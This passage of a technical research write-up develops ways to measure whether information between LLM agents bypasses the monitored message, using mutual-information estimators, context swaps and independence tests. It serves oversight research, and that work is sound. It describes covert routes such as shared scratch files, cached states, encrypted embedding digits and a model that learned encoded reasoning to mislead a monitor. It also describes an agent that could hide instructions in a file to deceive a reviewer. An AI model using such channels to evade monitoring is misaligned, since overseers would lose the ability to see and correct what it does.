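When there are too many contexts to list, the analyst draws K of them from the posterior. The estimate for one episode is then

log p(a|c,m,v) − log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(a|cₖ,m,v) ]

and its average over episodes estimates I(C;A|M,V).

### A lower bound, an upper bound and a cap

The direction of the error depends on whether the true context c is one of the K. Suppose it is, and the other K − 1 are fresh draws from the posterior. Shuffle the list and give it to a guesser who knows the receiver's probabilities and has to pick out the true context. Before the guesser sees the action, every position on the list is equally likely, because all K contexts come from the same distribution. Afterwards, the guesser should give context k the probability

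p(a|cₖ,m,v) / Σⱼ p(a|cⱼ,m,v)

The estimate equals log K plus the log of this probability for the true context. On average, that is log K minus the guesser's remaining uncertainty. This difference is the information the action gives about the true context's position on the list. It can't exceed log K (4 bits for K = 16), the same limit as for InfoNCE. It also can't exceed I(C;A|M,V), because the position affects the action only through the context listed there. So the estimate is, in expectation, a lower bound on I(C;A|M,V).

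Another version leaves out the true context and draws all K contexts afresh. The average inside the logarithm is then unbiased, but its logarithm is too low in expectation, by Jensen's inequality. Because the estimate subtracts this logarithm, it is an upper bound in expectation.

Both bounds are standard in Bayesian experimental design, a field that chooses experiments by how much their outcomes should reveal about an unknown quantity. The unknown quantity corresponds to the private context, and the outcome to the action. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that the lower bound can't be tight when the true information exceeds the cap. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) proves the cap and shows that the version without the true sample can grow without limit.

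In the example of the file and the branch, with a 90% match rate and a true CMI of 0.53 bits, the expected estimates are:

| Contexts in the average (K) | True context included | True context left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 4 | 0.41 bits | 0.69 bits |
| 16 | 0.50 bits | 0.56 bits |

The 0.27 is the average of two equally likely cases. If the one extra context has the same release branch as the true one, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, and the expected estimate is the full 0.53.

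*On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain* (2023) proves that the lower bound never falls in expectation as K rises. In this example, both errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains on the lower bound and then computes the upper bound to check that the lower one is tight. An overseer needs the upper bound to show that a bottleneck binds.

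The upper bound can be infinite when a leak is exact. If the executor always copies the release branch, there is a 1 in 65,536 chance that all 16 drawn contexts have the other branch. The average is then zero and the estimate is infinite. This makes the expected value infinite too, although an analyst might never see an infinite estimate.

### What a wrong reference distribution does

Suppose the analyst draws contexts from some other distribution q(c) instead of the posterior. With many draws, the error takes the same form as with a poor generator of comparison actions, and the estimate approaches

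I(C;A|M,V) + D( p(a|m,v) ‖ q(a|m,v) )

where q(a|m,v) is the average of the receiver's probabilities over q. A wrong reference therefore makes the estimate too high.

For example, suppose one of two files is buggy, and the main agent writes its name both in the message and in a shared scratch file, which the executor always follows. The CMI for the buggy file's name is zero, because the message already reveals it. If an analyst ignores the message and draws contexts at random, half of them will name the other file, and the executor would have edited that one instead. The average probability of the actual edit is then 0.5, so the estimate is 1 bit.

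That bit comes from a real bypass, although it isn't part of the CMI. If the executor used only its message and view, its probabilities would be the same under every context, and the estimate would be zero for any q. So an analyst who wants only an upper bound can leave out the true context and draw from any convenient distribution, but the estimate may be far above the CMI. Adding the true context to a list of badly chosen ones does not produce a lower bound.

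### When the actions can be listed

A receiver that picks among a few tools allows a large saving. Instead of scoring only the action that occurred, the analyst scores every possible action under each context and takes the exact average:

Σₐ p(a|c,m,v) log [ p(a|c,m,v) / p(a|m,v) ]

This removes the noise from the receiver's random choice. In the branch example, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits across episodes, while the sum over both branches is 0.53 bits in every episode. If the analyst can also list the contexts, the calculation for a given message needs no sampling, and the two bounds are unnecessary.

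The list of actions must account for all the probability. An executor might write the same tool call with different spacing or argument order, and each version has its own probability. The analyst can add up the probabilities of the versions that parse to the same action and assign the remainder to an "other" category.

### Finding contexts that fit the message

Sampling from the context posterior is the hard step. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) notes that it is usually hard to sample an unknown quantity given an observed outcome, and uses Bayes' theorem to rewrite the problem so that samples from the prior are enough. This works in experimental design because the reference distribution there is the prior. In I(C;A|M,V), the reference distribution depends on the message, so the analyst has to infer the contexts from the message.

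For a finite set of contexts, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior directly:

p(c|m,v) ∝ p(c|v) p(m|c,v)

The last factor is the sender's probability of writing m from context c, which the analyst gets by scoring the message under each context. The analyst then divides the results by their total to get weights wₖ that sum to 1, and replaces the plain average with the weighted sum Σ wₖ p(a|cₖ,m,v). This sum is exact if the set covers every possible context, but can be too high or too low if the set is only a sample.

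A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, 1/Σ wₖ². It equals K when the weights are equal and falls to 1 when one context has all the weight. Suppose there are 16 equally likely contexts, and each token of the message again favours the true one over each of the others by 0.1 nats.

| Message length | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 14.0 |
| 30 tokens | 2.9 |
| 50 tokens | 1.2 |
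| 100 tokens | 1.001 |

If the 16 contexts are the only possible ones, this collapse is accurate. The message reveals the context, so H(C|M) is small, and the CMI can't exceed H(C|M). If the 16 are a sample from a much larger set, the collapse may only mean that the sample missed other contexts that fit the message.

Suppose an analyst has a log of 1,000 coding episodes, each on a different repository, and uses the other 999 contexts as alternatives. A message about a login bug in one repository has almost no chance of coming from any of the other contexts, so the true context gets all the weight. The ratio is then 1 and the estimate is zero in every episode, even if the release branch leaks every time.

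The analyst can instead build alternatives that are likely to fit, by copying the true context and changing one detail that the message doesn't mention. Let B be the release branch and R the rest of the context. The chain rule gives

I(C;A|M,V) = I(R;A|M,V) + I(B;A|M,V,R)

An analyst who changes only the branch measures the last term, which can't be larger than the total. As with a coarsened context, a clearly positive result is good evidence of dependence, but a result of zero applies only to the branch. The analyst still needs the weights, because the branch may have affected the message's wording.

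The weights are harder to compute when the sender does hidden reasoning before it writes, because p(m|c,v) is then an average over all the reasoning it might have done from that context. The recorded reasoning came from the true context. If the analyst leaves it in the prompt while scoring alternative contexts, the message will look about equally likely under all of them, and the weights will come out too even. Sampling new reasoning from each context avoids this but requires more model calls. For short, fixed-form messages, it is simpler to run the sender many times from each context and count how often it writes m.

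### Scoring the receiver as it actually runs

If the analyst mistakenly scores the action using a prompt rebuilt from only the message and the task description, the estimate is exactly zero for every system. That prompt is the same for every context cₖ, so all the probabilities are equal and the log ratio is 0. The analyst has assumed that the executor saw nothing except M and V, which is what the estimate was meant to test.

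The receiver's probabilities must come from the live system, with every route around the message left intact. For each private context, the analyst gives that context to the sender, holds the message at m, and lets retrieval, shared files and tools operate as usual. The analyst then scores the action on the input that reaches the receiver's model. If the operator passes cached states between agents, scoring must start from those states, because recomputing them from the text would erase the traces of the private context. Scoring must also use the receiver's own sampling settings, since a lower temperature, for example, concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

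A bypass can be random. Suppose the executor commits to whichever branch is checked out, and the main agent leaves the release branch checked out 90% of the time. Given the checked-out branch, each possible choice by the executor has probability 1 or 0. An analyst who runs each context once and scores the action on that one input will measure the information the checked-out branch provides about the action, which is 1 bit. To get the CMI of 0.53 bits, the analyst has to run each context several times and average the executor's probabilities across those runs before taking logarithms.

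The same problem arises when the receiver reasons before it acts. After the reasoning, its choice is often nearly certain, so scoring the action with the recorded reasoning in the prompt doesn't give p(a|c,m,v). One solution is to count the reasoning as part of the action A. The product of the token probabilities is then the probability of the reasoning and action together. Adding text to A can't lower the CMI, so an upper bound near zero for the two together also holds for the action alone.

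### Two studies that use the estimator

Anwar and colleagues used the version that includes the true sample to estimate I(M;A|C), the information that a model's reasoning and output share given the prompt. Their training method already generated 16 responses to each prompt. They scored each output after all 16 reasoning texts, including its own, for a total of 256 scores per prompt. They divided each log ratio by the length of the output and used the result as a reward.

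As a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained under pressure to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy moved together on programming problems (rank correlation 0.93) and mathematics problems (0.87), but not on a task of translating mathematical statements into a formal language (−0.1). Adding the information reward raised the final estimate on the programming problems from 0.004 to 0.030 nats per token, and the monitor's accuracy from 28% to 89%.

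On the mathematics problems, however, the final estimate without the information reward averaged −0.160, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across seeds. Mutual information can't be negative, and a value this far below zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing by length could cause it, because a negative ratio on a short output then counts for more than a positive one on a long output. A mismatch between the probabilities used for sampling and those used for scoring could also produce a negative estimate. Either way, the estimate is useful as a training signal but doesn't measure an amount of information.

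An estimate based on the model's own probabilities also includes information in a text that only the model can read. In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for misleading the monitor. In one run it learned to write heavily encoded reasoning, and that run had by far the highest estimate, although the model mostly failed the task. Including this information is an advantage when measuring bypasses, because a private code in the message won't be counted as a second channel.

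*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a small model summarises a document for a larger one. It estimates how much information the summary carries about the document, given the query. On LongHealth, a set of questions about patient records, the researchers took 20 documents, generated 20 summaries of each, and scored every summary under all 20 documents, which required 8,000 scores per estimate.

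Larger summarising models gave higher estimates. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model conveyed 5.4 times as much information per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter version. But the estimates for the largest Qwen and Gemma models reached the cap, which for 20 documents is 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits. An estimate at the cap shows only that a summary identifies its document among the 20. He et al. describe the estimator as unbiased, but their proof of the cap means it can't be unbiased when the true information is above the cap.

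Their reference distribution is also a problem because it draws comparison documents from the whole dataset, even when the query names the patient. For such a query only one document is plausible, so the summary can add little about which document it came from, and the conditional mutual information (CMI) should be close to zero. An estimate near 3 nats would then be almost entirely divergence caused by the wrong reference distribution. The estimate is still useful for comparing summarising models, which was the purpose of the study. In a test of a bottleneck, though, the same shortcut could give an estimate of the bypass far larger than the CMI.

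Both studies had an easy sampling problem. Anwar and colleagues needed reasoning texts that fit a prompt, which the model produces whenever it runs, and He and colleagues took their documents from a dataset. To measure information that bypasses the reasoning, Anwar and colleagues would have had to find other prompts that could lead to the same reasoning text, but a long text usually fits only one prompt. Even for the easier problem, mutual information remains difficult to estimate for language models in practice, as He, Narayan and colleagues write in *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?*

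### Cost in model calls

With N episodes and K contexts for each, the estimate takes about N × K scores from the receiver, plus the sender's scores for the weights. Scoring is faster than generation because the model processes all the tokens of a given text in parallel. Each alternative context may also require a rerun of the system to obtain the receiver's input, and with slow tools this can take longer than the scoring. In a typical experiment, Anwar and colleagues dedicated one of four GPUs to computing token probabilities. They put the average cost of a training run at about $100, which covers the training as well as the token probabilities.

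The number of contexts and the number of episodes control different errors. *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) gives the variance of the version without the true sample as proportional to

A/N + B/(NK)

where A and B are constants that depend on the problem. Adding contexts reduces the bias and the B term, but only more episodes reduce the A term. (Anwar and colleagues state that the variance of their estimate for a single response falls in proportion to 1/K. That can't hold in general, because the log ratio varies between responses even when the average is exact.)

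Reaching a typical error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ evaluations, according to *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022), so reducing the error tenfold requires about a thousand times as many evaluations. In the branch example, the bias is about 0.46/K bits and the standard error is 0.95/√N bits. Reducing each to 0.1 bits takes 5 contexts and 90 episodes, or 450 scores, while reaching 0.01 bits takes 46 contexts and about 9,000 episodes, or more than 400,000 scores.

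Listing every combination of context, message and action takes much less computation where it is possible. In the coding task with four files, four branches and one-field messages, there are 8 possible messages, and 4 contexts fit each. If the context fixes the rest of the executor's input, the analyst can get exact values for p(a|c,m,v) by scoring 16 actions on each of 32 inputs, which makes 512 scores. The sender's scores add 32 more, two messages for each of 16 contexts.

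### When an API hides the probabilities

Many commercial APIs return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Those few may be enough if the analyst asks the receiver to give its choice as a single letter, although this changes the system slightly. Otherwise the analyst can run the receiver repeatedly under each context and count its actions. With four contexts, four possible actions and 100 runs per context, the plug-in bias for one message is 3·3/(2·400), or 0.011 nats, which is small enough to correct. The coding task would need 3,200 runs. Counting doesn't work for long free-text actions, which hardly ever repeat.

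Another option is to take the probabilities from an open model. He and colleagues did this for most of their summarising models, because the smallest ones sometimes assigned high probability to nonsense. They compared three substitutes of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that each shifted the estimates by a fixed amount without changing how they rose with model size. Such estimates are good enough for ranking models, but the shift makes it hard to show that a value is near zero. Negative estimates can be evidence of a shift, but He and colleagues set them to zero, which also biases the average upwards when the true value is near zero.

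Using a substitute model for the sender does less harm than using one for the receiver. A substitute sender distorts only the weights. If the list includes every context, the resulting error can't make the estimate too low, and it disappears when the receiver's probabilities don't vary with the context. With a substitute receiver, the analyst measures how a different model responds to the private context. That model might ignore a note that the real receiver follows, and the estimate would then miss the bypass.

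## Changing the sender's context while the message stays fixed

I(C;A|M) is zero whenever the private context can be worked out from the message, even if the receiver ignores the message. Suppose the main agent tosses a fair coin and writes the result C in both its message and a scratch file, and the executor ignores the message and copies the file. The executor's action depends entirely on the file, but nobody can tell this from logs, because the message and the file agree in every episode.

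An experimenter can make the message and the sender's private context disagree by keeping the message at 0 while changing the context to 1. The executor's action then changes from 0 to 1. This experiment is a context swap, and in this system every swap flips the action.

### How to run a context swap

1. Run the sender with private context c. Store its message m exactly as the receiver would get it, along with the receiver's own view v.
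2. Reset the system to its starting state and give the sender a different context c′. Let it work, so that it leaves the notes, files and tool state it would leave with c′, but discard the message it writes.
3. Deliver the stored m to a fresh receiver with the same v, and record the action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to get a distribution of actions.
5. Do the same with the original c in place of c′. These are the reruns with nothing changed.
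6. Compare the two distributions.

The experimenter has to replace the old context everywhere it is stored. If the experimenter edits only the sender's prompt after the sender has finished, the scratch file still holds the old context, and the executor will still read it. Stored memories, the retrieval index, the checked-out branch and any cached states also have to be replaced. If a full swap shows an effect, the experimenter can then swap these one at a time to look for the route by which the context reaches the executor.

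Step 5 is necessary because a model that samples its output may act differently on two identical runs. Suppose there are two possible branches and the executor commits to the release branch 90% of the time. Two runs with nothing changed then differ in 18% of cases, and two runs with opposite release branches differ in 82%. If the executor commits to the release branch only 60% of the time, those figures are 48% and 52%. The distributions of actions are easier to tell apart than the counts of changed actions, because the probability of committing to a given branch moves from 60% to 40%. With about 50 runs under each context, that difference is two standard errors above zero.

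### Controlled direct effects and information flow

Mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that separates the routes by which a cause acts, calls the result of a swap a controlled direct effect. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

CDE(m) = E(A | do(C=1, M=m)) − E(A | do(C=0, M=m))

The operator "do" marks values that an experimenter sets instead of observing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this quantity captures the direct effect at one value of the mediator (here the message) and cannot capture the indirect effect, so a swap can't show how much of the context's influence travels through the message.

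The natural direct effect compares outcomes when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. In medicine this is hard to determine, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With agents, the stored message is the value the mediator had under c. If the sender and receiver use separate random numbers, averaging the swap's effect over the messages the sender writes from c gives the natural direct effect of changing c to c′.

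To express the effect in bits, Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, defined a quantity they call information flow. Applied to one message, it is

I(C→A | do(M)) = Σ p(m) p(c) p(a|do(c,m)) log₂ [ p(a|do(c,m)) / Σ p(c′) p(a|do(c′,m)) ]

where the inner sum runs over c′. This is the formula for the CMI with two changes. The receiver's probabilities come from interventions, and the contexts come from their overall distribution p(c) instead of the context posterior p(c|m), because forcing a message on the receiver does not change what the sender knows.

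The copied bit is one of their examples. The table shows the probability that the action is 1 for three executors that would produce identical logs.

| Context and file | Message | Follows the message | Follows the file | Follows them if they agree, otherwise guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the top two rows occur without intervention, and the CMI is zero for all three executors. The information flow is zero for the executor that follows the message, 1 bit for the one that follows the file, and 0.31 bits for the one that guesses when the message and file conflict. No estimator that works from logs can distinguish these systems, whatever its sample size.

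### What conditional mutual information leaves out

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses the same kind of case to argue that CMI can misstate causal strength. The paper distinguishes ignoring an arrow in a causal diagram from cutting it. An observer who ignores the arrow from context to action predicts the action from the message alone, and the resulting error is the CMI. Cutting the arrow means giving the receiver a context drawn at random from p(c). In the coding system, the experimenter could do this by shuffling the scratch files among episodes while leaving the messages in place.

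They define causal strength as the divergence between the system's real behaviour and its behaviour after the cut, and prove that for a single arrow it equals

I(C;A|M) + D( p(a|m) ‖ p_cut(a|m) )

where p_cut is the distribution of actions after the cut. The second term is never negative, so the CMI can only understate causal strength. This is also the sum that an analyst gets by estimating the CMI from token probabilities with contexts drawn from p(c) instead of the posterior. What counted as an error there is, on this account, the part of the influence that the CMI misses. For the executor that copies the file, the CMI is zero and the second term is the full bit.

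Janzing and colleagues also criticise information flow because it falls to zero when the imposed variable determines the cause. This can't happen in a single exchange, because fixing the message leaves the context free to vary. In a long conversation, an earlier message can shape the sender's later context, so the experimenter then has to set that context as well.

All these averages can understate the effect of a rare context. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lottery. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, but so few people win that the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to zero. Suppose the main agent's context records a security incident in one episode out of 1,000, and the executor reacts to the record even though the message doesn't mention it. The entropy of that record is 0.011 bits, so the CMI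 for it can't be higher, even if the executor's reaction is drastic. A swap from "no incident" to "incident" shows the full reaction.

### When the swap and the CMI agree

The two agree exactly if the experimenter draws the replacement contexts from the posterior p(c|m,v) and nothing else links the sender's context to the receiver's action. The second condition means that setting a context has the same effect on the action as observing it:

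p(a|do(c,m,v)) = p(a|c,m,v)

The information measure computed from the swapped runs is then the CMI. If the message also reveals nothing about the part of the context that matters to the receiver, that part's posterior equals its overall distribution, and information flow and causal strength also equal the CMI. The example with the file and the branch meets these conditions. The message names only the file, the direct effect concerns only the branch, and all three measures give 0.53 bits.

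Common causes violate the second condition. If the main agent and the executor share a random seed, they may privately pick the same one of two equally good fixes, and the CMI can be 1 bit. But when the experimenter overwrites the main agent's choice, the executor's choice stays the same, so the swap has no effect. A positive CMI in the log combined with swaps that have no effect therefore suggests a shared seed, a mixture of model versions, or something missing from V.

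If there are no common causes, and swapping one context for another never changes the action distribution for any message or pair of contexts, then the CMI is zero. The converse holds only if every context can occur with every message. The copied bit fails this requirement completely, since each message occurs with only one context. The long messages of ordinary agents come close to failing it because they nearly identify the sender's context.

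### Messages paired with contexts that would never produce them

The main objection to context swaps is that they give the receiver inputs it would never normally encounter. An executor might read a message about a login bug next to a scratch file about a payment system. Its actions may then be a reaction to the mismatch and weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

Swapping the context can create an effect by making the context contradict the message. Suppose the executor checks the message against the scratch file and raises an alarm if they differ. In ordinary use they always match, so the executor never raises an alarm and its action carries no information about the context. Under a swap it raises one every time. Ay and Polani give an example with this structure, in which the CMI is zero and the information flow is 1 bit. The swap correctly reveals a route from the file to the executor,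 but it measures the size of the effect in a situation that doesn't arise in ordinary use.

A contradiction between the new context and the message can also hide an effect. If the new scratch file is about a different repository, the executor may dismiss it as irrelevant and stop taking the release branch from it. The swap then shows no effect, even though the executor takes the branch from the scratch file in every ordinary episode.

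One reply is to swap only among contexts that could plausibly have produced the message, for instance by changing a single detail that the message doesn't mention. This avoids both problems but loses the advantage over the CMI. In the copied-bit example, only one context fits each message, so no plausible swap is possible.

Another reply is to allow unusual pairs and measure how unusual they are. If the sender's token probabilities are available, the natural measure is

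log p(m|c,v) − log p(m|c′,v)

which is near zero when the new context would have produced the message about as readily as the old one. In the earlier example of a 100-token message in which each token favours the true context by 0.1 nats, it is 10 nats. The experimenter can then plot the size of the effect against this number. An effect that is just as large for ordinary pairs as for strange ones is unlikely to be a reaction to strangeness.

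The strange pairs are also useful to an overseer. A main agent could try to mislead a reviewer by writing a harmless message and putting different instructions in a shared file. The message and the file would then disagree, perhaps for the first time, and only a swap can show in advance which one the executor would follow.

The coding task with four files and four branches allows both types of swap. When the message is "file=3", changing the release branch gives plausible pairs of message and context, and measures the leak that the CMI would also detect. Changing the buggy file in the main agent's records gives pairs that never occur, and tests whether the executor takes the file name from the message. There are 64 combinations of file message and context, so running each 50 times would take 3,200 runs.

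### A swap inside one model

CASE, the method by Wang and colleagues, aims at the same condition as a binding bottleneck, with the question as C, the reasoning as M and the final answer as A. The researchers also prove a bound that connects the CMI to swaps:

I(C;A|M) ≤ average of D( p(a|c,m) ‖ p(a|c′,m) )

The average is over messages and over pairs of contexts drawn independently from the posterior for each message. It is the earlier upper bound from left-out contexts, with a single draw, so if swapping one plausible context for another barely changes the action distribution, the CMI must be small. In the branch example, the bound is 1.27 bits and the true value is 0.53 bits. With a 60% match rate, the bound is 0.06 bits, about twice the true value.

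Wang and colleagues don't compute this bound, because the true answer distributions are unknown. They train on data meant to push the two distributions together:

- Ordinary examples contain a question, reasoning and a correct answer, written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.
- Counterfactual examples keep the question but replace the reasoning with an argument for a different answer, which becomes the new target.
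- Biased examples keep the reasoning and answer but add a false hint to the question, such as a professor's belief in a wrong option.
- Empty examples keep the reasoning and answer but remove the question.

The model learns to write reasoning only from the ordinary examples. On the other three sets, the training loss covers the answer alone.

When the trained model answers, an attention mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question's tokens in any layer. Multiple-choice options stay visible, and on true-or-false tasks the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the answer depends on which claim is being judged. The cached states of the reasoning can still carry traces of the question, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge and count as part of the reasoning. If M is defined as only the words of the reasoning, these traces let the question influence the answer outside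 M.

To test the result, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed, replaced the question with one that called for a different answer, and counted how often the final answer changed. This is a context swap, although it takes place within one model. Each figure is based on 500 questions.

| Answers changed by the swap | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 35.8% | 32.4% | 38.2% | 10.4% |
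| Llama 3.1 8B, CASE | 0.2% | 0.8% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 40.4% | 38.2% | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, CASE | 0.8% | 2.8% | 36.6% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, untuned | 42.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, CASE | 1.4% | 4.4% | 17.8% | 18.0% |

On the two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, the effect almost disappears, mostly because of the mask. With Llama on ARC-Easy, training alone lowered the figure to 23.0%, and the mask alone to 1.8%. The untuned models also show how swap results can differ from the CMI. A page of reasoning about fossils usually leaves little doubt about which question it addresses, so the CMI between question and answer would be close to zero even in a model that changes its answer in a third of swaps.

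On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, two of the three models showed the opposite result. Here too the mask seems responsible. The trained Llama model changed 22.6% of its answers with no mask, 48.0% with 80% of the question masked, and 65.0% with all of it masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble keeping its verdict stable when the claim is hidden.

Sampling noise could account for some of this, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7 and the researchers report no reruns with the question unchanged. But noise alone can't produce 65%, because two independent draws from one distribution over "true" and "false" differ at most half the time. Either traces of the new question reached the answer through the states of the reasoning, or the rerun differed from the original run in some other way. Reruns with the question unchanged would help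 separate these explanations.

The same gap affects the comparison between masking the question and deleting it. To test deletion, the experimenters had the trained Llama model write its reasoning, then removed the question and had the model answer from the reasoning text. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 93.8% after deletion and 94.4% with the mask, while the swap changed 20.2% of answers after deletion and 0.2% with the mask. On ARC-Challenge, the swap changed 18.0% of answers after deletion and 0.8% with the mask. Wang and colleagues conclude that masking works better because it preserves the states the model formed while the question was visible.

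Deleting the question may still be the better guarantee. A model that never receives the question can't respond to a change in it, so the 20.2% must come from something else, such as sampling noise or answer options that changed along with the question. This test can therefore give a score of about 20% even when the model has no access to the question. The very low figures under the mask are more informative, since noise would only have raised them. They suggest that on multiple-choice science questions the model makes little use of any traces of the question in its reasoning states.

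### Swapping the message instead

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change another agent's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents to play simple matrix games with a message channel, leaving the agents to invent their own signals. They found that the messages gave information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent.

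One way to measure a message's causal influence is to change the message and observe how the receiver responds. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, uses a similar measure as a reward in training and reports that this improved communication between agents.

Lowe and colleagues also describe an averaging problem that applies to context swaps. In their example, one agent truthfully announces its move, and the other always makes the best response. If the payoffs are random in each game, the second agent makes each of its two moves half the time whatever the announcement, so messages and moves look independent when averaged over games. Comparisons before and after a swap likewise have to be made within each task, because opposite effects cancel when tasks are combined.

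*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that pass internal states instead of words. It holds the receiver's context fixed and compares four settings: no message, the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about a different problem from the same test set, and a message the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation.

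Comparing the current message with no message shows whether having a message matters. Comparing it with a message from another problem shows whether its content matters, and comparing it with the receiver's own message shows whether a separate sender adds anything. The researchers test signalling separately, by trying to decode from the message whether the sender's own answer was right.

They ran a system that relays the sender's KV cache, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The last two columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

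| Model and test | Total effect of the message | Effect of another problem's message | Added by the current problem's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the smaller model on GSM8K, the total is close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancel, each with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. On MATH-500, more than half of the smaller model's gain remained when the message concerned a different problem. That part of the gain can't come from information about the current problem, so a higher score after adding a channel doesn't prove that the sender's knowledge reached the receiver.

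A separate sender was not always necessary. On GSM8K, the smaller model did 2.00 points worse with the sender's message than with one it generated itself, though the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the larger model did 10.00 points better with the sender's message, with an interval from 2.5 to 20. The MATH-500 samples were small, with 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, in one run each, so gains of 15 and 10 points are net differences of nine and four problems. None of the plotted intervals for these content and sender effects was narrow enough to pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin.

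Zhang and Emu use more careful baselines than the CASE experiments. To measure effects on the receiver's predictions, they compare probability distributions instead of sampled answers, and they measure the numerical noise between identical runs. As replacements, they prefer real messages from other problems to random noise, and they check how far each replacement departs from ordinary messages and how unstable it makes the receiver. A context swap needs the same controls. Replacing a context with itself should have no effect beyond the noise, and a planted leak should have a clear effect.

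Like I(M;A|C), its counterpart for logged data, a message swap can't detect a bypass. The audit assumes that, of all the paths between the agents, only the declared message changes. If the sender had also left its answer in a shared file, the file would have stayed in place in all four settings, and the receiver's no-message score would have included any benefit from it. Neither this audit nor CASE changes one agent's private context while another receives the same message.

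## Deciding whether the dependence is zero or negligible

An analyst can use measurements of I(C;A|M) to argue that a bypass exists, which requires showing that C and A are dependent given M. Arguing instead that the bottleneck binds, or nearly does, requires showing that this dependence is smaller than a stated amount. A test that finds no significant dependence does not establish either claim.

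In the earlier context swap with an executor that commits to the release branch 60% of the time, 50 runs under each context put the expected difference about two standard errors above zero, so a test at the usual 5% significance level would miss the leak roughly half the time. With fewer runs it would miss the leak more often, which gives an experimenter who hopes to find no bypass a reason to collect too little data.

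### Why no test works for every kind of message

A test of whether C and A are independent given M should rarely reject independence when it holds, say at most 5% of the time. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that when the conditioning variable is continuous, any test that keeps to this limit for every conditionally independent distribution also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. This is true however strong the dependence and however large the sample, so the test does no better than rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

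Message embeddings show why it is hard to test whether the CMI is zero. The last decimal places of an embedding could hold an encrypted copy of the private context. If they do, the message determines the context and the CMI is zero. If those digits are random, the context may still add information about the action. An analyst without the key can't distinguish these cases from any finite log, so a test that detects the dependence when the digits are random will also raise false alarms when they hold the encrypted copy.

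Ordinary independence doesn't have this problem, because an analyst can always compare the data with shuffled copies. The theorem also applies only when the conditioning variable is continuous. With only two possible messages, the analyst can test the episodes for each message separately and combine the results. Exact token strings are discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But if no message in a log recurs, the analyst has much the same problem, and any test has to rely on an assumption about the messages or the contexts.

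Shah and Peters propose coding the release branch and the executor's branch as 0 or 1, training one model to predict each from the message, and testing whether the two models' errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate stays near its chosen level if the product of the models' mean squared errors, measured against the true probabilities, is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes and two equally good models, each model's typical error must be well below 10 percentage points. The test misses dependence that cancels out across messages. In the earlier XOR example, context and action always agree after one message and always disagree after the other, so the average correlation is zero although the CMI is 1 bit.

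The tests that Chen and colleagues study sort similar messages into bins. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they test for independence given the bin, rather than given the message itself. With text, this binning can create false bypasses because it coarsens the message.

### When the experimenter assigns the contexts

Conditional independence becomes testable if the analyst knows the context posterior, p(c|m,v). Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced a test for this situation, the conditional randomisation test, in *Panning for Gold* (2016). For agents it works as follows:

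1. Choose a statistic T that should be large when there is a bypass, such as the plug-in CMI or the gap between two predictors.
2. Compute T on the real log.
3. Make a copy of the log with every message, view and action unchanged. For each episode, draw a new context from p(c|m,v) without looking at the action.
4. Compute T on the copy, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K copies.
5. Count the copies whose T is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(K + 1).

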